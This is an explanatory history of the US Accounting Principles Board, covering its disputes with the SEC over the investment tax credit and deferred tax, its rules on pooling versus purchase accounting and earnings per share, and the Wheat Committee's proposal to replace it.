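When the board lacked a study of its own, it could sometimes draw on research by universities and other professional bodies. It had also acted against the conclusions of several finished studies. The committee found that projects often started without a clear account of the issues or of what evidence would persuade the board, so a researcher could spend four years on a question other than the one the members wanted answered.

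Slow research does not explain why the search for basic principles stalled. Moonitz and Sprouse delivered both studies within three years of the programme's start, and the board promptly rejected them. The committee suggested that a more productive research staff might have made the board more effective, which is plausible for subjects such as leases, where the board usually acted within two years of receiving a study.

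### Was there a theory to find?

Accountants have explained the failure in two ways. The first is that the profession needed a theory and the board refused the one it was offered. The Seidman Committee, which did not endorse Sprouse and Moonitz's theory, argued that without agreed concepts there was no lasting basis for judging how to treat a particular subject, and that each new problem would reopen the same arguments.

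The board's statement of April 1962 supports this explanation. In it, the board objected that the proposals were too far from current practice. It did not claim that a holding gain of $2 would mislead the shop's investors. The Powell Committee had asked for more than a survey of practice. Any theory that could choose between FIFO and LIFO would have contradicted what many respectable companies were doing, so a board that judged theories by their closeness to practice was likely to reject the useful ones.

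The other explanation is that accounting rests on conventions, so there were no basic principles to derive. Wheat and colleagues wrote that accounting, unlike physics, has no natural laws beneath it and must rely on conventions designed to meet chosen objectives. They thought the long debate about fundamental concepts might have produced "more heat than light". Blough, who had spent three decades trying to identify accepted principles, said in 1967 that accounting was an art and not a science.

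The studies give this explanation some support. The postulate that people exchange most goods is true whether the shop values its unit at the $14 it paid or the $16 it would pay now. An accountant needs a further reason to prefer one figure, and Littleton's complaint about the missing links suggests that Sprouse and Moonitz had not made that reason clear enough.

But there can still be good reasons to choose one figure over the other, even though the choice doesn't follow from any postulate. An investor who wants to know what the shop has earned from its customers has good reason to prefer $14, while one who wants to know what it would cost to replace the stock needs $16. Researchers could test which figure helps investors predict future profits, but only if someone had first decided that the accounts were meant for prediction.

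The Powell Committee asked its researchers for postulates without deciding whom accounts should serve, although Spacek had raised that question by demanding fairness to several groups. In 1971 the Institute gave the question of objectives to a separate study group under Robert Trueblood, a former member of the board.

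## Could the Board make companies follow its opinions?

The APB could not itself make companies follow its opinions. It had to rely on their auditors, who belonged to the Institute, and on the SEC, which could refuse a public company's accounts. In the winter of 1962–63, three large audit firms refused to follow the Board's second Opinion, and the SEC then accepted an alternative that the Board had rejected.

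### A tax credit for new machines

The dispute began in October 1962, when Congress passed a Revenue Act that included an investment tax credit. The Kennedy administration wanted companies to invest more, and the credit let a company that bought new equipment subtract a percentage of the cost from its tax bill.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $100,000, expects it to last ten years, and earns a 7 per cent tax credit, which cuts its tax bill by $7,000. Without the credit, it would have reported a profit of $50,000 for the year. If it counts the whole credit at once, it reports $57,000. If it spreads the credit over the machine's life, it adds $700 a year and reports $50,700. Either way, it pays the same tax, and the credit adds $7,000 to its profits over ten years.

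Accountants who wanted to spread the credit saw it as a reduction in the cost of the machine. If the manufacturer had taken $7,000 off the price, the buyer would not have reported a $7,000 profit. Counting the credit at once also let a company improve its profit in a poor year by ordering equipment in December. Those who wanted to count it at once saw the credit as a reduction in tax, and companies normally report a lower tax bill in the year they get it.

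The example leaves out the 1962 law's requirement that a company subtract the credit from the cost it could depreciate for tax. The buyer of the machine could therefore deduct only $93,000 over the ten years. At the 52 per cent tax rate of the time, losing $7,000 of deductions added $3,640 to its tax, so the credit was worth only $3,360, or 48 per cent of its face value.

Some accountants therefore proposed a "48–52" method. The company would count $3,360 as profit at once and hold back the other $3,640 to offset the higher taxes to come. If it depreciated the machine evenly for tax, its first-year profits would be:

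| | Simple example | Under the 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| Count the benefit at once | $57,000 | $53,360 |
| Spread the benefit over ten years | $50,700 | $50,336 |

### Opinion No. 2 and the SEC's reply

The credit applied to purchases made in 1962, so companies needed to know how to account for it before they closed their books. The Board circulated a draft on 1 November and issued Opinion No. 2 in December, telling companies to spread the credit. Regulated industries, however, could in some circumstances count all of it at once.

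Fourteen of the Board's twenty members voted in favour, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Barr (1963), the SEC's chief accountant, explained in *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements* that all six dissenters wanted the Board to allow the 48–52 method as well. One of them preferred the Board's method but thought the other acceptable if companies disclosed it.

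The dissenters included the representatives of four of the eight largest audit firms. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*, three of the four said their firms would not follow the Opinion, because they believed they could justify departing from it. Government officials and companies also protested that the credit would encourage less investment if companies could not report the benefit immediately. The machine saved its buyer $7,000 in tax under any accounting method, so this argument depended on managers caring about reported profit as well as cash. Many managers did care about reported profit, because shareholders and lenders judged them by it.

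*Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) defines such lobbying as pressure on a standard setter not to issue a standard, usually with an open or implied threat. The protests from companies and officials roughly fit that definition, although the Board had already issued the Opinion. The three audit firms did more damage, because the Board relied on auditors to apply its Opinions, and a company audited by one of the three now had no reason to expect its auditor to object if it ignored this one.

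On 21 December 1962 a delegation from the Board met four SEC commissioners and several of their staff in Washington. The commissioners also read extensive written arguments and heard informal ones about the credit itself and about whether to back the Board's answer as the only acceptable one.

On 10 January 1963, in Accounting Series Release No. 96, the SEC announced that it would accept either the Board's method or the 48–52 method. A company could count the full credit at once only if it was in a regulated industry whose regulator authorised or required this. The buyer of the machine could therefore report $50,336 or $53,360. It had to disclose its method and the amounts if they were material.

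In the release, the SEC cited the "substantial diversity of opinion" among responsible people as its reason. It had said in Accounting Series Release No. 4, in 1938, that it would tolerate a disclosed method with substantial authoritative support unless it had already published a contrary view. It had published nothing on the new credit, and the dissent of four large firms was obvious evidence of support for the 48–52 method. The firms had therefore helped make that method acceptable by refusing to follow the Opinion.

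The SEC could still have published a view backing the Board. Zeff writes that the SEC "was lobbied into allowing an alternative method". Barr gave a more principled explanation, that the commissioners recognised that the argument for treating the credit as a tax reduction was valid. Both may be right, because the commissioners heard from the lobbyists and read the Board's dissents in the same few weeks.

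Barr also played down the conflict, saying that the SEC and the Board disagreed only about the 48–52 method, which was the main point in dispute. In theory, an auditor who approved the alternative had to justify departing from the Opinion and consider whether to qualify his report. By June 1963 Barr had seen only one report with a qualification on this point. Companies were accounting for the credit in so many ways that his staff insisted on an explanation whenever one was missing.

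The Board's first Opinion had met no such resistance. It dealt with new tax guidelines on depreciation and required companies to allow for postponed tax, an issue over which three electricity companies had gone to court in 1959. Barr thought the lack of resistance might be due to two releases in which the SEC had already stated its position on postponed tax. By contrast, the Board had acted on the investment credit before it knew what the SEC would accept.

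### Defeat in 1964, 1967 and 1971

In the Revenue Act of 1964, Congress removed the rule that reduced a machine's depreciable cost. The full $7,000 was now a lasting benefit, so companies no longer had a reason to hold back 52 per cent of it. They now chose between $57,000 and $50,700, as in the simple example.

In March 1964 the Board gave in and accepted, in Opinion No. 4, that companies could count the whole credit at once. It acknowledged that its Opinions depended on general acceptance. Zeff (2007), in *The SEC Preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*, counts eleven dissents and nine qualified assents across the two Opinions, and says the long debates exhausted the Board.

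Leonard Spacek dissented from Opinion No. 4, complaining that neither the Board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for the investor, and that the Board had approved "accounting of the type that precipitated the 1929 financial crisis". This was an exaggeration, because a careful reader who knew that a company had counted $7,000 at once, and how long the machine would last, could work out the other figure in a minute. Shareholders in the 1920s could rarely do that. But Spacek was right that the Board had not changed its mind about which method was better for investors. It had accepted the second method because enough companies and auditors insisted on it.

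The Board tried again to require a single method in 1967, when the credit returned after a break, and failed. It tried once more in 1971, when Congress was restoring the credit for a second time. As the SEC Historical Society recounts, Congress then added a provision to the Revenue Act of 1971 that barred anyone from requiring a company to use a particular method for the credit in accounts that a federal agency regulated.

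This defeat was more complete than the one in 1963, when the SEC chose not to support the Board but could have changed its mind later. The SEC now had no power to require the Board's method. Publicly traded companies, which had the strongest reasons to care about the rule, had a legal right to choose their own.

### What an Opinion required of an auditor

The three firms could defy Opinion No. 2 without breaking any Institute rule. Since 1948 the Institute's standards had required auditors to state whether a company's accounts followed generally accepted accounting principles. An auditor who failed to point out a material departure from those principles could be guilty of a discreditable act under the Institute's code of ethics, but neither rule mentioned the Board's Opinions.

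The Powell Committee rejected Alvin Jennings's plan for binding statements. It wanted the Council, the Institute's governing body, to make a statement binding only rarely, and the Board to rely otherwise on accountants accepting its Opinions as "high authority". The Board's charter said only that people were expected to regard Opinions as authoritative expressions of accepted principles. In March 1964 the Institute's Executive Committee admitted that nobody could be sure companies would follow the Opinions or that auditors would disclose departures from them.

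Jennings became the Board's chairman in 1963, and the Board soon asked for more authority. According to Wheat and colleagues, the members voted 11 to 8 in June 1963 to propose that auditors report any departure from an Opinion, as well as any departure from GAAP. The Executive Committee rejected the proposal because it seemed to recognise two sets of standards. In March 1964 the committee offered the Council a much stronger proposal, under which an Opinion, once in effect, would be the only generally accepted principle on its subject unless the Council rescinded it.

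Under that rule, an auditor whose client departed from an Opinion would have had to tell readers that the item did not follow GAAP. Most of the Council thought this defined GAAP too narrowly. They voted instead that auditors should disclose material departures from Opinions, and left the details to the Seidman Committee.

The Council unanimously adopted the committee's recommendations on 2 October 1964 and sent them to members in a Special Bulletin. The bulletin defined generally accepted principles as those with substantial authoritative support, which was also the SEC's test. An Opinion automatically counted as substantial authoritative support, but a method that conflicted with an Opinion could also have that support.

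Suppose the company that earned $3 million and lost $2 million on an old factory still charged the loss to surplus after the Board opposed this in its 1966 Opinion. Its auditor had to decide whether the method had substantial authoritative support. If he thought it didn't, he had to qualify his opinion, decline to give one, or state that the accounts were wrong. If he thought it did, he could give a clean opinion, as long as his report or a footnote disclosed the departure from the Opinion and, where practicable, its effect on profit.

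This helped readers, because a footnote giving the $1 million profit under the Board's method let them correct the company's figure. But the company paid the auditor who decided whether its method had enough support. The bulletin would also have done little to stop the revolt of 1962, because the three firms could have signed clean opinions on the 48–52 method and added a footnote.

An auditor who omitted the footnote risked little. Under the bulletin, this was "substandard reporting", which a committee of the Institute was asked to look into, but it did not breach the code of ethics. In 1965 the Seidman Committee recommended making the omission a breach after about three years, to give members time to adapt. The Council approved the change in 1969 and put it to the members in a postal ballot, but it narrowly missed the required two-thirds majority. The Institute did not make the omission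 a breach until it adopted Rule 203 of a new code, after it had decided to replace the Board.

### Did companies follow the Opinions anyway?

Wheat and colleagues found in 1972 that auditors had rarely disclosed departures under the bulletin. They also wrote that, with few exceptions, accountants who dealt with the SEC had followed the Opinions voluntarily, even when the debate beforehand had been fierce.

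Complying with the Opinions was easy in the early years because they required little. Zeff notes that the Board had issued only five by the end of 1964 and that none of them had narrowed accepted practice. After 1965 the Board issued stricter Opinions on pensions, income taxes and mergers, but disclosed departures stayed rare. Some auditors may have left out the footnote disclosing a departure, since no ethics rule penalized the omission. But public companies' accounts also had to satisfy the SEC's staff, who gave the Opinions great weight, so general compliance is the likelier explanation for those companies.

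Homer Kripke, a law professor, objected in 1970 that by using the Opinions to judge filings, the SEC might in effect be making rules without the public notice and comment that federal law required. Wheat and colleagues doubted this, partly because SEC staff settled most accounting questions by commenting on individual filings. They added that nobody had ever challenged the SEC on these grounds, and that the SEC did not simply enforce whatever the Board decided, since it had sometimes permitted or required companies to do the opposite of what an Opinion said.

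In 1969 the Institute's staff began publishing interpretations, a less formal kind of guidance on points that the Opinions had left vague. By the end of 1971 they had issued 144, as well as a long booklet on earnings per share. The Board's chairman and two officials had to approve each interpretation, but the Board did not formally vote on it. Auditors might still have to justify departing from one. The chairman said interpretations let the Board act faster, as it had on computer leasing. Wheat and colleagues sympathised with an overworked part-time board, but worried that it was creating a second class of Opinion without the deliberation that a two-thirds vote required.

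### The SEC overrules the Board on deferred tax

The 1964 bulletin applied to the CAP's old bulletins as well as the Board's Opinions, so the Board had to decide which of the old bulletins should remain in force. During this review in 1965, it took up an apparently minor question about department stores' balance sheets.

A store that sells a sofa on instalments reports its profit at once but can wait to pay tax on that profit until the customer pays. The store lists the customer's debt as a current asset because it expects to collect the cash in the normal course of business. The question was whether it should then list the postponed tax as a current liability.

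Lenders care about the answer because they compare the two totals. A store with $90 million of current assets and $45 million of current liabilities has $2 for every $1 it will soon owe. If it adds $15 million of postponed tax to its current liabilities, it has only $1.50. Some retailers' bond contracts also required them to keep a minimum of working capital, the difference between the two totals.

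Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, showed the tax as a current liability because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, insisted. Its bigger rival Sears, Roebuck, which had a different auditor, did not. Sears had postponed $454 million of tax, equal to a third of its current liabilities. Montgomery Ward's president asked Spacek, who ran Arthur Andersen, why his company should be penalised. Spacek proposed that Montgomery Ward show the tax as current for one more year. If he could not get the Board to make every company do the same by the end of 1965, Montgomery Ward could switch to Sears's method.

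In June 1965 the Board unanimously agreed with Spacek and put the rule in a draft. The retailers objected that a store that keeps selling on credit never pays off its total postponed tax, because new amounts replace the old. The Financial Executives Institute, which represented company finance officers, said the Board should wait for research already under way. In September the Board voted 14 to 2 to drop the rule and have a subcommittee study it.

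George Catlett, who had taken over Spacek's seat on the Board, was convinced that the other firms had given in to their clients. His firm had lost the vote, but good evidence supports him. Retailers including Sears had written to the Board against the rule, and the members had heard no important new argument since June. Still, client pressure probably doesn't explain every vote. Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells had already doubted that companies should record postponed tax at all, so the surprise was their support in June.

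Arthur Andersen then asked the SEC to impose the rule itself. On 22 November, four Board members met the commissioners in Washington. The SEC's chairman, Manuel Cohen, told them that his staff had urged the profession in August 1950 to take a firm position. He said people had strongly suggested that the SEC should act "if you cannot or will not move with reasonable dispatch". Herman Bevis of Price Waterhouse argued that the companies showing the tax as current mostly had small amounts of it. Cohen replied, partly in jest, that companies seemed to call the tax current only when it was too small to matter.

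The SEC published its rule, *Accounting Series Release No. 102*, two weeks later, on 7 December. From then on, a company that listed its instalment debts as current assets had to list the related tax as a current liability. The release noted that some companies had recently stopped showing the tax as current and that others planned to follow if their competitors did not change. *Accounting for Deferred Taxes* reported that the retailers hoped the Board would eventually decide the other way and the SEC would reconsider.

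Zeff calls the release unprecedented because the SEC had never before issued such a rule after the profession had considered a question and declined to act. He also thinks the release may have encouraged the Board to address pensions and income taxes in 1966 and 1967.

### Horngren, Burton and the SEC's "partnership"

Charles Horngren, an accounting professor who served on the Board for five years, made his complaint about top and lower management in 1972. In a passage Zeff quotes, he said the Board did an enormous amount of unpaid work and had "just enough freedom to want to continue the arrangement". He thought critics were unfair to call the Board timid, because it had no assurance that the SEC would support it.

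John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, disagreed. In a 1973 interview he described a partnership that worked best with "mutual nonsurprise", and the next year he denied that either side was superior. Zeff suggests that Burton may have been thinking of the new FASB, which the SEC respected more. If so, the two men were describing different bodies.

Burton's description fits much of the routine work. The SEC's staff suggested subjects for the Board, commented on its drafts and met regularly with a committee of the Institute. But the SEC had the final say when the two disagreed. In 1963 it allowed companies more variety in their accounting than the Board wanted, and in 1965 it allowed them less than the Board would have. In 1969 its chief accountant got the Board to turn a planned Opinion on changing prices into a nonbinding Statement. In 1973, the year of Burton's interview, the SEC overruled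 the Board on what companies must disclose about their leases.

Horngren's explanation for the Board's timidity is less convincing. It fits the investment credit, where the Board took a firm position and the SEC undercut it, but not the instalment sales. Barr had told the Board in writing in June 1965 that he favoured the stricter rule, and the members still dropped it after the retailers complained.

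Unlike lower management, the Board also had some authority of its own. It could issue Opinions without the SEC's permission, and they applied to private companies that the SEC did not regulate, as long as a member of the Institute audited those companies. The SEC was not always at the top either, since Congress overruled both it and the Board on the investment credit.

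## What turned critics against the Board in the late 1960s?

The APB lost much of its support over how companies accounted for mergers. Many companies bought others in the 1960s, and a popular accounting method let the buyers leave much of the price out of their accounts. In August 1970, more than ten years after its research on the subject began, the Board restricted this method but did not abolish it. By then it had also replaced a broad standard on earnings per share with a very detailed one, and critics complained that it was writing a cookbook.

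### Purchase and pooling

Suppose a buyer issues new shares worth $100 million in exchange for all the shares of another company, the target. The target's books show net assets (assets less liabilities) of $40 million, but an appraiser would value them at $60 million. The remaining $40 million of the price, which accountants call goodwill, is for things the appraiser can't value one by one, such as loyal customers and a good reputation.

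Under the purchase method, the buyer records the target at the price it paid, as it would for equipment. Under the pooling of interests method, the buyer treats the merger as two groups of shareholders joining together and adds the target's existing book values to its own.

| | Purchase | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable net assets recorded | $60 million | $40 million |
| Goodwill recorded | $40 million | None |
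| Extra depreciation, if spread over 10 years | $2 million a year | None |
| Goodwill expense, if spread over 40 years | $1 million a year | None |

The buyer therefore reports $3 million a year less pre-tax profit under the purchase method for the first ten years, and $1 million a year less for the next 30. The total difference is $60 million, which is the part of the price that a company that uses pooling never records.

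Before 1970 the gap could be smaller, because companies could choose how to account for goodwill and many never charged it against profit. A buyer that left goodwill on its balance sheet would have reported only $2 million a year less profit than under pooling.

### Why acquisitive companies preferred pooling

Many investors judged a company by its earnings per share, which is its profit divided by the number of its shares. Suppose the buyer has 10 million shares, each worth $50, and earns $20 million a year, or $2 a share. The target earns $8 million. The buyer issues 2 million new shares to pay the $100 million. Ignoring tax, its results are:

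| | Before the merger | Pooling | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $20 million | $28 million | $25 million |
| Shares | 10 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| Earnings per share | $2.00 | $2.33 | $2.08 |

Earnings per share rise by 17 per cent under pooling and 4 per cent under purchase, although neither business has improved. They rise because investors value the buyer at 25 times its earnings, while the buyer paid only 12.5 times the target's earnings. If investors keep paying 25 times earnings, the pooled company's shares will rise to about $58, and the company can use them to buy another business.

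Pooling also let a buyer report profits by selling assets it had just acquired. Suppose the target owned a building recorded on its books at $5 million but worth $12 million. If the buyer soon sold the building for $11 million, it would report a profit of $6 million under pooling but a loss of $1 million under purchase accounting.

Pooling also let a buyer that merged in December count the target's profit for the whole year, whereas under the purchase method it could count only what the target earned after the merger. But the pooled company also had to add the target's profits to its own figures for earlier years, so a careful reader could see that the combined business had not suddenly grown.

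Abraham Briloff, an accounting professor in New York, became the best-known critic of these practices, attacking them in a 1967 article, "Dirty Pooling", and later in the financial weekly *Barron's*. He argued that pooling let companies suppress the real cost of their acquisitions and then report the difference as profit when they sold the assets. Briloff picked examples that made his point, so they are better evidence of what pooling allowed than of how often companies abused it. He wrote for investors as well as accountants, and he blamed auditors for approving the results.

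### How practice outran the rules

*A Current Accounting Controversy* (Simpson, 1971) traces pooling to the 1920s, when accountants used it for combinations of a parent company and its own subsidiary. No outsider sold anything in such a merger, so there was little reason to change the figures in the books. The CAP first recognised the method in Bulletin 40 (1950) and revised the tests for it in Bulletin 48 (1957). The CAP looked mainly at whether the owners of both companies remained owners of the combined one. It also considered the companies' relative size and whether the business and its managers continued.

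The CAP suggested that a target's shareholders should receive at least 5 to 10 per cent of the votes in the combined company. In the example, they receive 2 million of the 12 million shares, or 17 per cent, which would pass this test. As more companies merged, their accountants interpreted even these loose tests generously. Simpson describes how Comptometer Corporation bought U.S. Business Forms, a partnership, half in cash and half in shares. One partner took only cash, one took only shares, and the third took some of each. Comptometer treated the cash half as a purchase and the share half as a pooling. Its auditor, the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange all accepted this, although at least one owner had sold out entirely for cash.

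Other companies bought back their own shares for cash and then gave those shares to the target's owners. Simpson points out that this had the same effect on the combined company as paying the owners in cash, because the money left the company either way.

Pooling's supporters acknowledged the abuses but thought the Board could stop them with better tests. The Accounting Principles Board's *Business Combinations* (Opinion No. 16, 1970) sets out their case at length. They argued that when a company pays with its own shares, nothing leaves the combined business, and both groups of shareholders still bear its risks. They also objected that the purchase method revalues only the target's assets. The buyer's own buildings stay at their old cost, even if their book values are just as out of date.

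They also doubted the goodwill figure. The buyer's shares might be worth $100 million partly because investors were optimistic about the buyer. If the share price fell by a fifth the week before the merger, the same 2 million shares would produce goodwill of $20 million instead of $40 million, although the target hadn't changed.

Supporters of the purchase method replied that the buyer could have sold the 2 million shares to the public and paid the target's owners in cash, which everyone agreed would be a purchase. The owners could also take the shares and sell them the next day. The share deal and the cash deal differ so little that it is hard to see why one should produce $3 million a year more profit. The objection about revaluing only one company is a fair criticism of historical cost, but it applies equally when a company buys a single building.

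### The Board's retreat

Neither of the Institute's two research studies supported keeping pooling in general use. Arthur Wyatt concluded in 1963 that pooling had no basis in a merger of independent companies. In 1968, George Catlett and Norman Olson of Arthur Andersen found no theoretical justification for it and recommended eliminating it except in rare cases.

According to Wheat and colleagues, the Board took 128 months to reach an Opinion, longer than for any other it had issued. Wyatt's study took the first 43 months, from December 1959. The Board had his answer for the other 85, so slow research accounts for only about a third of the delay. Meanwhile, the SEC was pressing for an Opinion.

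In October 1969 the Board circulated a first draft that would have restricted pooling. In February 1970 it issued a formal draft for comment, the AICPA's *Proposed APB Opinion* (1970), which covered mergers and intangible assets such as goodwill. This draft would have let companies pool only if neither was more than three times the size of the other. The buyer in the example would have failed this test because its shareholders kept five times as many shares as the target's owners received.

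The draft also required companies to charge goodwill against profit within 40 years. In 1969, members of the SEC had suggested a limit of five years. Under that limit, the buyer would have had to charge $8 million a year, enough to offset everything the target earned. Over 40 years, the charge was only $1 million a year.

Companies and the Financial Executives Institute lobbied against the draft. Some opponents argued that there would be fewer mergers without pooling. Like the protests over the investment credit, this argument made sense only if managers cared about reported profit as well as cash. Three Board members answered that companies had merged before pooling existed and that accounting should neither encourage nor discourage mergers.

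The Board first relaxed the size limit to nine to one, which the buyer in the example would have met, and then dropped it. Lobbying probably had much to do with this, but pooling's supporters also had a reasonable objection to the limit. If a merger qualifies because shareholders continue to share its risks, it should not matter whether one group is three times or ten times as large as the other. But without a size limit, almost any merger paid for in shares qualifies.

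### Opinions Nos. 16 and 17

In August 1970 the Board issued Opinion No. 16 on mergers and Opinion No. 17 on goodwill and other intangible assets. The SEC Historical Society notes that the Board could have combined them. The voting helps explain why it did not. Opinion No. 16 passed by 12 votes to 6, exactly the two-thirds it needed, and Opinion No. 17 passed by 13 to 5. Catlett voted for No. 16 but against No. 17, because he thought companies should not show goodwill as an asset at all. If he had voted against a combined Opinion for that reason, it would have failed.

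Catlett's vote for Opinion No. 16 is also odd, because his own study had recommended eliminating pooling in almost every case. He may have thought some restriction was better than none.

The Board decided that pooling and purchase were both acceptable, though never for the same merger. If a merger met every condition, the companies had to pool, and if it failed any of them, they had to use the purchase method. The law firm Wiggin and Dana counts twelve conditions. For example:

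- Neither company could have been a subsidiary of another corporation in the previous two years.
- The companies had to complete the merger within a year of starting it, unless a lawsuit or a government proceeding delayed them.
- The buyer had to issue ordinary voting shares in exchange for at least 90 per cent of the target's voting shares.

These conditions ended some of the worst practices. Under them, Comptometer could not have split its deal into half a purchase and half a pooling, and companies could no longer buy back shares specially to use in a pooling. But managers could also learn from the conditions how to arrange a merger to get the accounting they wanted. A buyer could pool if it exchanged its shares for 90 per cent of the target's, but not for 89 per cent, although the two deals were almost identical.

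All six dissenters thought the Opinion was too lenient. Milton Broeker, Leo Burger and Frank Weston would have allowed pooling only between companies of similar size. Sidney Davidson, Charles Horngren and J. S. Seidman wanted to abolish it and wrote that "the real abuse is pooling itself". They called the target's book value irrelevant compared to the price the parties had agreed on.

The six could not pass a stricter rule unless six of the other twelve members joined them. Those twelve would themselves have fallen short of two-thirds if they had lost a single vote. The two-thirds rule, which had earlier helped the CAP's members protect their clients' methods, now produced an Opinion that several of the members who voted for it may not have liked much.

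### From a broad standard to a detailed one

Mergers also made earnings per share harder to calculate, because many buyers paid with new and complicated securities, such as convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company has 5 million shares and $50 million of bonds that can be converted into 3 million new shares. If it earns $10 million after paying $2 million of interest on the bonds, it can report earnings of $2 a share. But if all the bondholders converted, the company would save the interest and earn $12 million on 8 million shares, or $1.50 a share. An investor who sees only the $2 figure does not know how many more shares may soon have a claim on the profits.

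The SEC's staff had drafted the outline of a rule on this problem before the Board addressed it in Opinion No. 9 (1966). The Board told companies to treat a convertible security as shares if most of its value came from the right to convert or from its other share-like features. The test was sensible, but the company and its auditor still had to judge where the value came from. Wheat and colleagues report that the standard proved inadequate in practice.

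In 1969 the Board replaced it with Opinion No. 15, which gave companies an arithmetical test. A company had to count a convertible bond as shares in its main figure if the bond's yield at issue was less than two-thirds of the rate banks charged their best customers. At a bank rate of 7.5 per cent, the cut-off was 5 per cent. The bonds in the example pay 4 per cent, so the company had to report $1.50.

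A company could try to get round the test by paying slightly more interest. At 5.1 per cent, the bonds would cost it $2.55 million a year instead of $2 million. Its profit would fall to $9.45 million, but it would not have to count the 3 million shares, so its main figure would rise from $1.50 to $1.89. The Board limited the effect by requiring a second figure that assumed all such conversions had taken place, so the company would still have to show $1.50, though less prominently.

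### The argument over the "cookbook"

Critics compared Opinions like this one to a cookbook. William Paton, a veteran accounting professor, complained in January 1971 that the Board was taking positions on "all sorts of minor points" and had begun to issue rigid rules instead of opinions. He thought the Board should never have taken up earnings per share.

Part of Paton's complaint is persuasive. A long list of rules encourages accountants to ask whether a security passes the test, when they should ask whether the figure would mislead an investor. The rules also create new questions. The Institute's staff had to publish a long booklet on how to calculate earnings per share, and a small company's accountant had to learn it.

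James Needham, an SEC commissioner and former accountant, admitted that many people thought only a "Philadelphia lawyer" could interpret Opinion No. 15. He defended it because "very resourceful people" had found so many ways to abuse the calculation. Wheat and colleagues agreed. They thought broad statements alone would not have satisfied the SEC and would have led other critics to accuse the Board of writing platitudes. "Good cooks do not sneer at cookbooks," they wrote, but they also warned the Board against trying to cover every rare case.

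Experience with earnings per share supported the defenders. The Board had tried a broad standard first and replaced it within three years. The CAP's general tests for pooling had also weakened under pressure from clients. A broad standard works only if auditors are willing to tell a client that its judgement is wrong, and an auditor who might lose the client finds it easier to point to a number in the rule.

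But detailed rules did not make up for the lack of a clear aim. In Opinion No. 15, the Board was trying to show investors how many shares the profits might be divided among, and readers could judge each rule by whether it helped do that. The Board had no comparable aim in drawing the line between purchase and pooling. The 90 per cent condition was precise, but the members did not agree that mergers on opposite sides of the line were different kinds of event.

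### The Board loses its supporters

More consultation was unlikely to satisfy the Board's critics. The Board sent about 10,000 copies of each draft to people and organisations outside the profession, and often received 500 to 1,000 letters in reply. Wheat and colleagues found that people accused it of ignoring the comments when it kept to its position, and of being spineless when it changed its mind. Its chairman, Philip Defliese, told Wheat's group that in twelve years the Board had issued four statements and 21 opinions, and had made many critics.

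Some accountants blamed the published dissents. The Hanson Committee, which reviewed the Board's operations for the Institute in 1969, recommended leaving them out of Opinions that had won two-thirds of the votes. It reported that many people thought public dissent had damaged the Board's image more than almost anything else. The Institute kept the dissents, which made it easier for readers of Opinion No. 16 to learn that a third of the Board thought the Opinion did not go far enough.

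The Board's more serious problem was with the audit firms. Its members' firms paid for most of its work, and partners of the eight largest audit firms traditionally held eight of its 18 seats. Since seven votes could block an Opinion, these partners could block any Opinion by voting together. Their firms also had to apply the Opinions to most large companies. After the merger dispute, some large firms threatened to withdraw their support.

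At least one of the firms remained dissatisfied. Arthur Andersen (1973) wrote to the new FASB on 28 June 1973 asking it to reconsider both Opinions, arguing that no subject was more important to business and investors than proper accounting for mergers.

According to Zeff, the Institute came under pressure to replace the Board in 1970. Robert Trueblood, a former Board member, had already said in August 1969 that the Board's achievements did not justify the people and money it had used. In January 1971 the Institute called leading accountants to a conference, which recommended an inquiry into how the profession should set its standards.

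## What did the Wheat Committee change?

The Wheat Committee persuaded the Institute to stop writing accounting rules itself and hand the work to a small board of full-time, salaried members. It wanted the work to stay in the private sector, and it did not change the SEC's legal powers. The Institute kept a good deal of influence, because its directors would appoint the trustees who chose the new board's members.

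### The committee and its instructions

The conference that led to the inquiry brought together 35 accountants from 21 firms for two days in January 1971. Marshall Armstrong, the Institute's president, said the profession faced, if not a crisis of confidence, at least a serious challenge to its ability to do its public duty. The conference recommended two studies. One, under Robert Trueblood, would consider what financial statements were for. The other, under Francis Wheat, would consider who should write the rules and how.

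Wheat, a corporate lawyer, had been an SEC commissioner from 1964 to 1969. Three of the other six members were partners in audit firms, including the senior partner of Price Waterhouse. The other three were an investment banker, the finance vice-president of General Motors and an accounting professor. Most of the committee were therefore neither practising accountants nor members of the Institute.

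The Institute asked the committee to find out what changes were needed "to attain better results faster". The committee could consider anything from small procedural changes to a full-time board with a court of appeal. But it was not supposed to judge the APB's Opinions, so it had to design a process for getting better results without saying what better results would have been.

The committee held a public hearing in November 1971, at which 17 people and groups spoke. It also met twice with the SEC. It delivered a unanimous report on 29 March 1972, less than eleven months after its first meeting.

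### Four criticisms of the APB

Wheat and colleagues thought the APB's design had probably been right for 1959, when the idea of enforceable accounting rules was not yet firmly established. By 1972 they saw four weaknesses in it:

- People would go on doubting whether part-time members were free from pressure by clients and others.
- Part-time members could not give urgent problems their continuous attention.
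- Every member had to be a certified public accountant and belong to the Institute, which limited the Board's skills and its base of support.
- A part-time board could not direct its research closely enough, and fewer than half of the studies the Institute had authorised were finished.

The committee was cautious in judging how much clients influenced the Board. Large firms could keep a Board member away from clients, and pressure from clients who wanted different things might cancel out. The committee suspected that a member's own partners put more pressure on him than clients did. But it thought appearances were probably the bigger problem, because even a mistaken belief that the Board gave in to industry would weaken the Board's position.

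The Board retreated on instalment sales in 1965 after retailers complained, which suggests that outside pressure did affect its decisions, rather than only appearing to. But the committee did not have to decide how often this happened, because it thought only a full-time board could remove the suspicion.

Defenders of the part-time system said members who still worked in their firms understood the practical problems, and that the firms were more willing to apply rules they had helped to write. The committee took these points seriously, but saw that the more a member's ties to his firm mattered, the harder it was to claim he was loyal only to the Board. Even the APB had reported in November 1970 that a strong majority of its members wanted a full-time chairman.

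### Should the government take over?

Supporters of a government body argued that the public had too much at stake to leave accounting rules to people with conflicts of interest. They said the rules had the practical effect of law, so an agency should write them under the procedures that bind other agencies. An agency could employ economists, lawyers and financial analysts as well as accountants. The federal government already set standards for aircraft, cars, food and drugs.

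Wheat and colleagues gave four reasons for keeping the work private:

- Government agencies might be more open to political pressure. The committee cited the 1971 law that let companies choose how to account for the investment credit.
- Agencies tended to be inflexible. The Interstate Commerce Commission had failed to modernise railroad accounting, and many people thought the SEC had held accounting back by opposing the use of current values.
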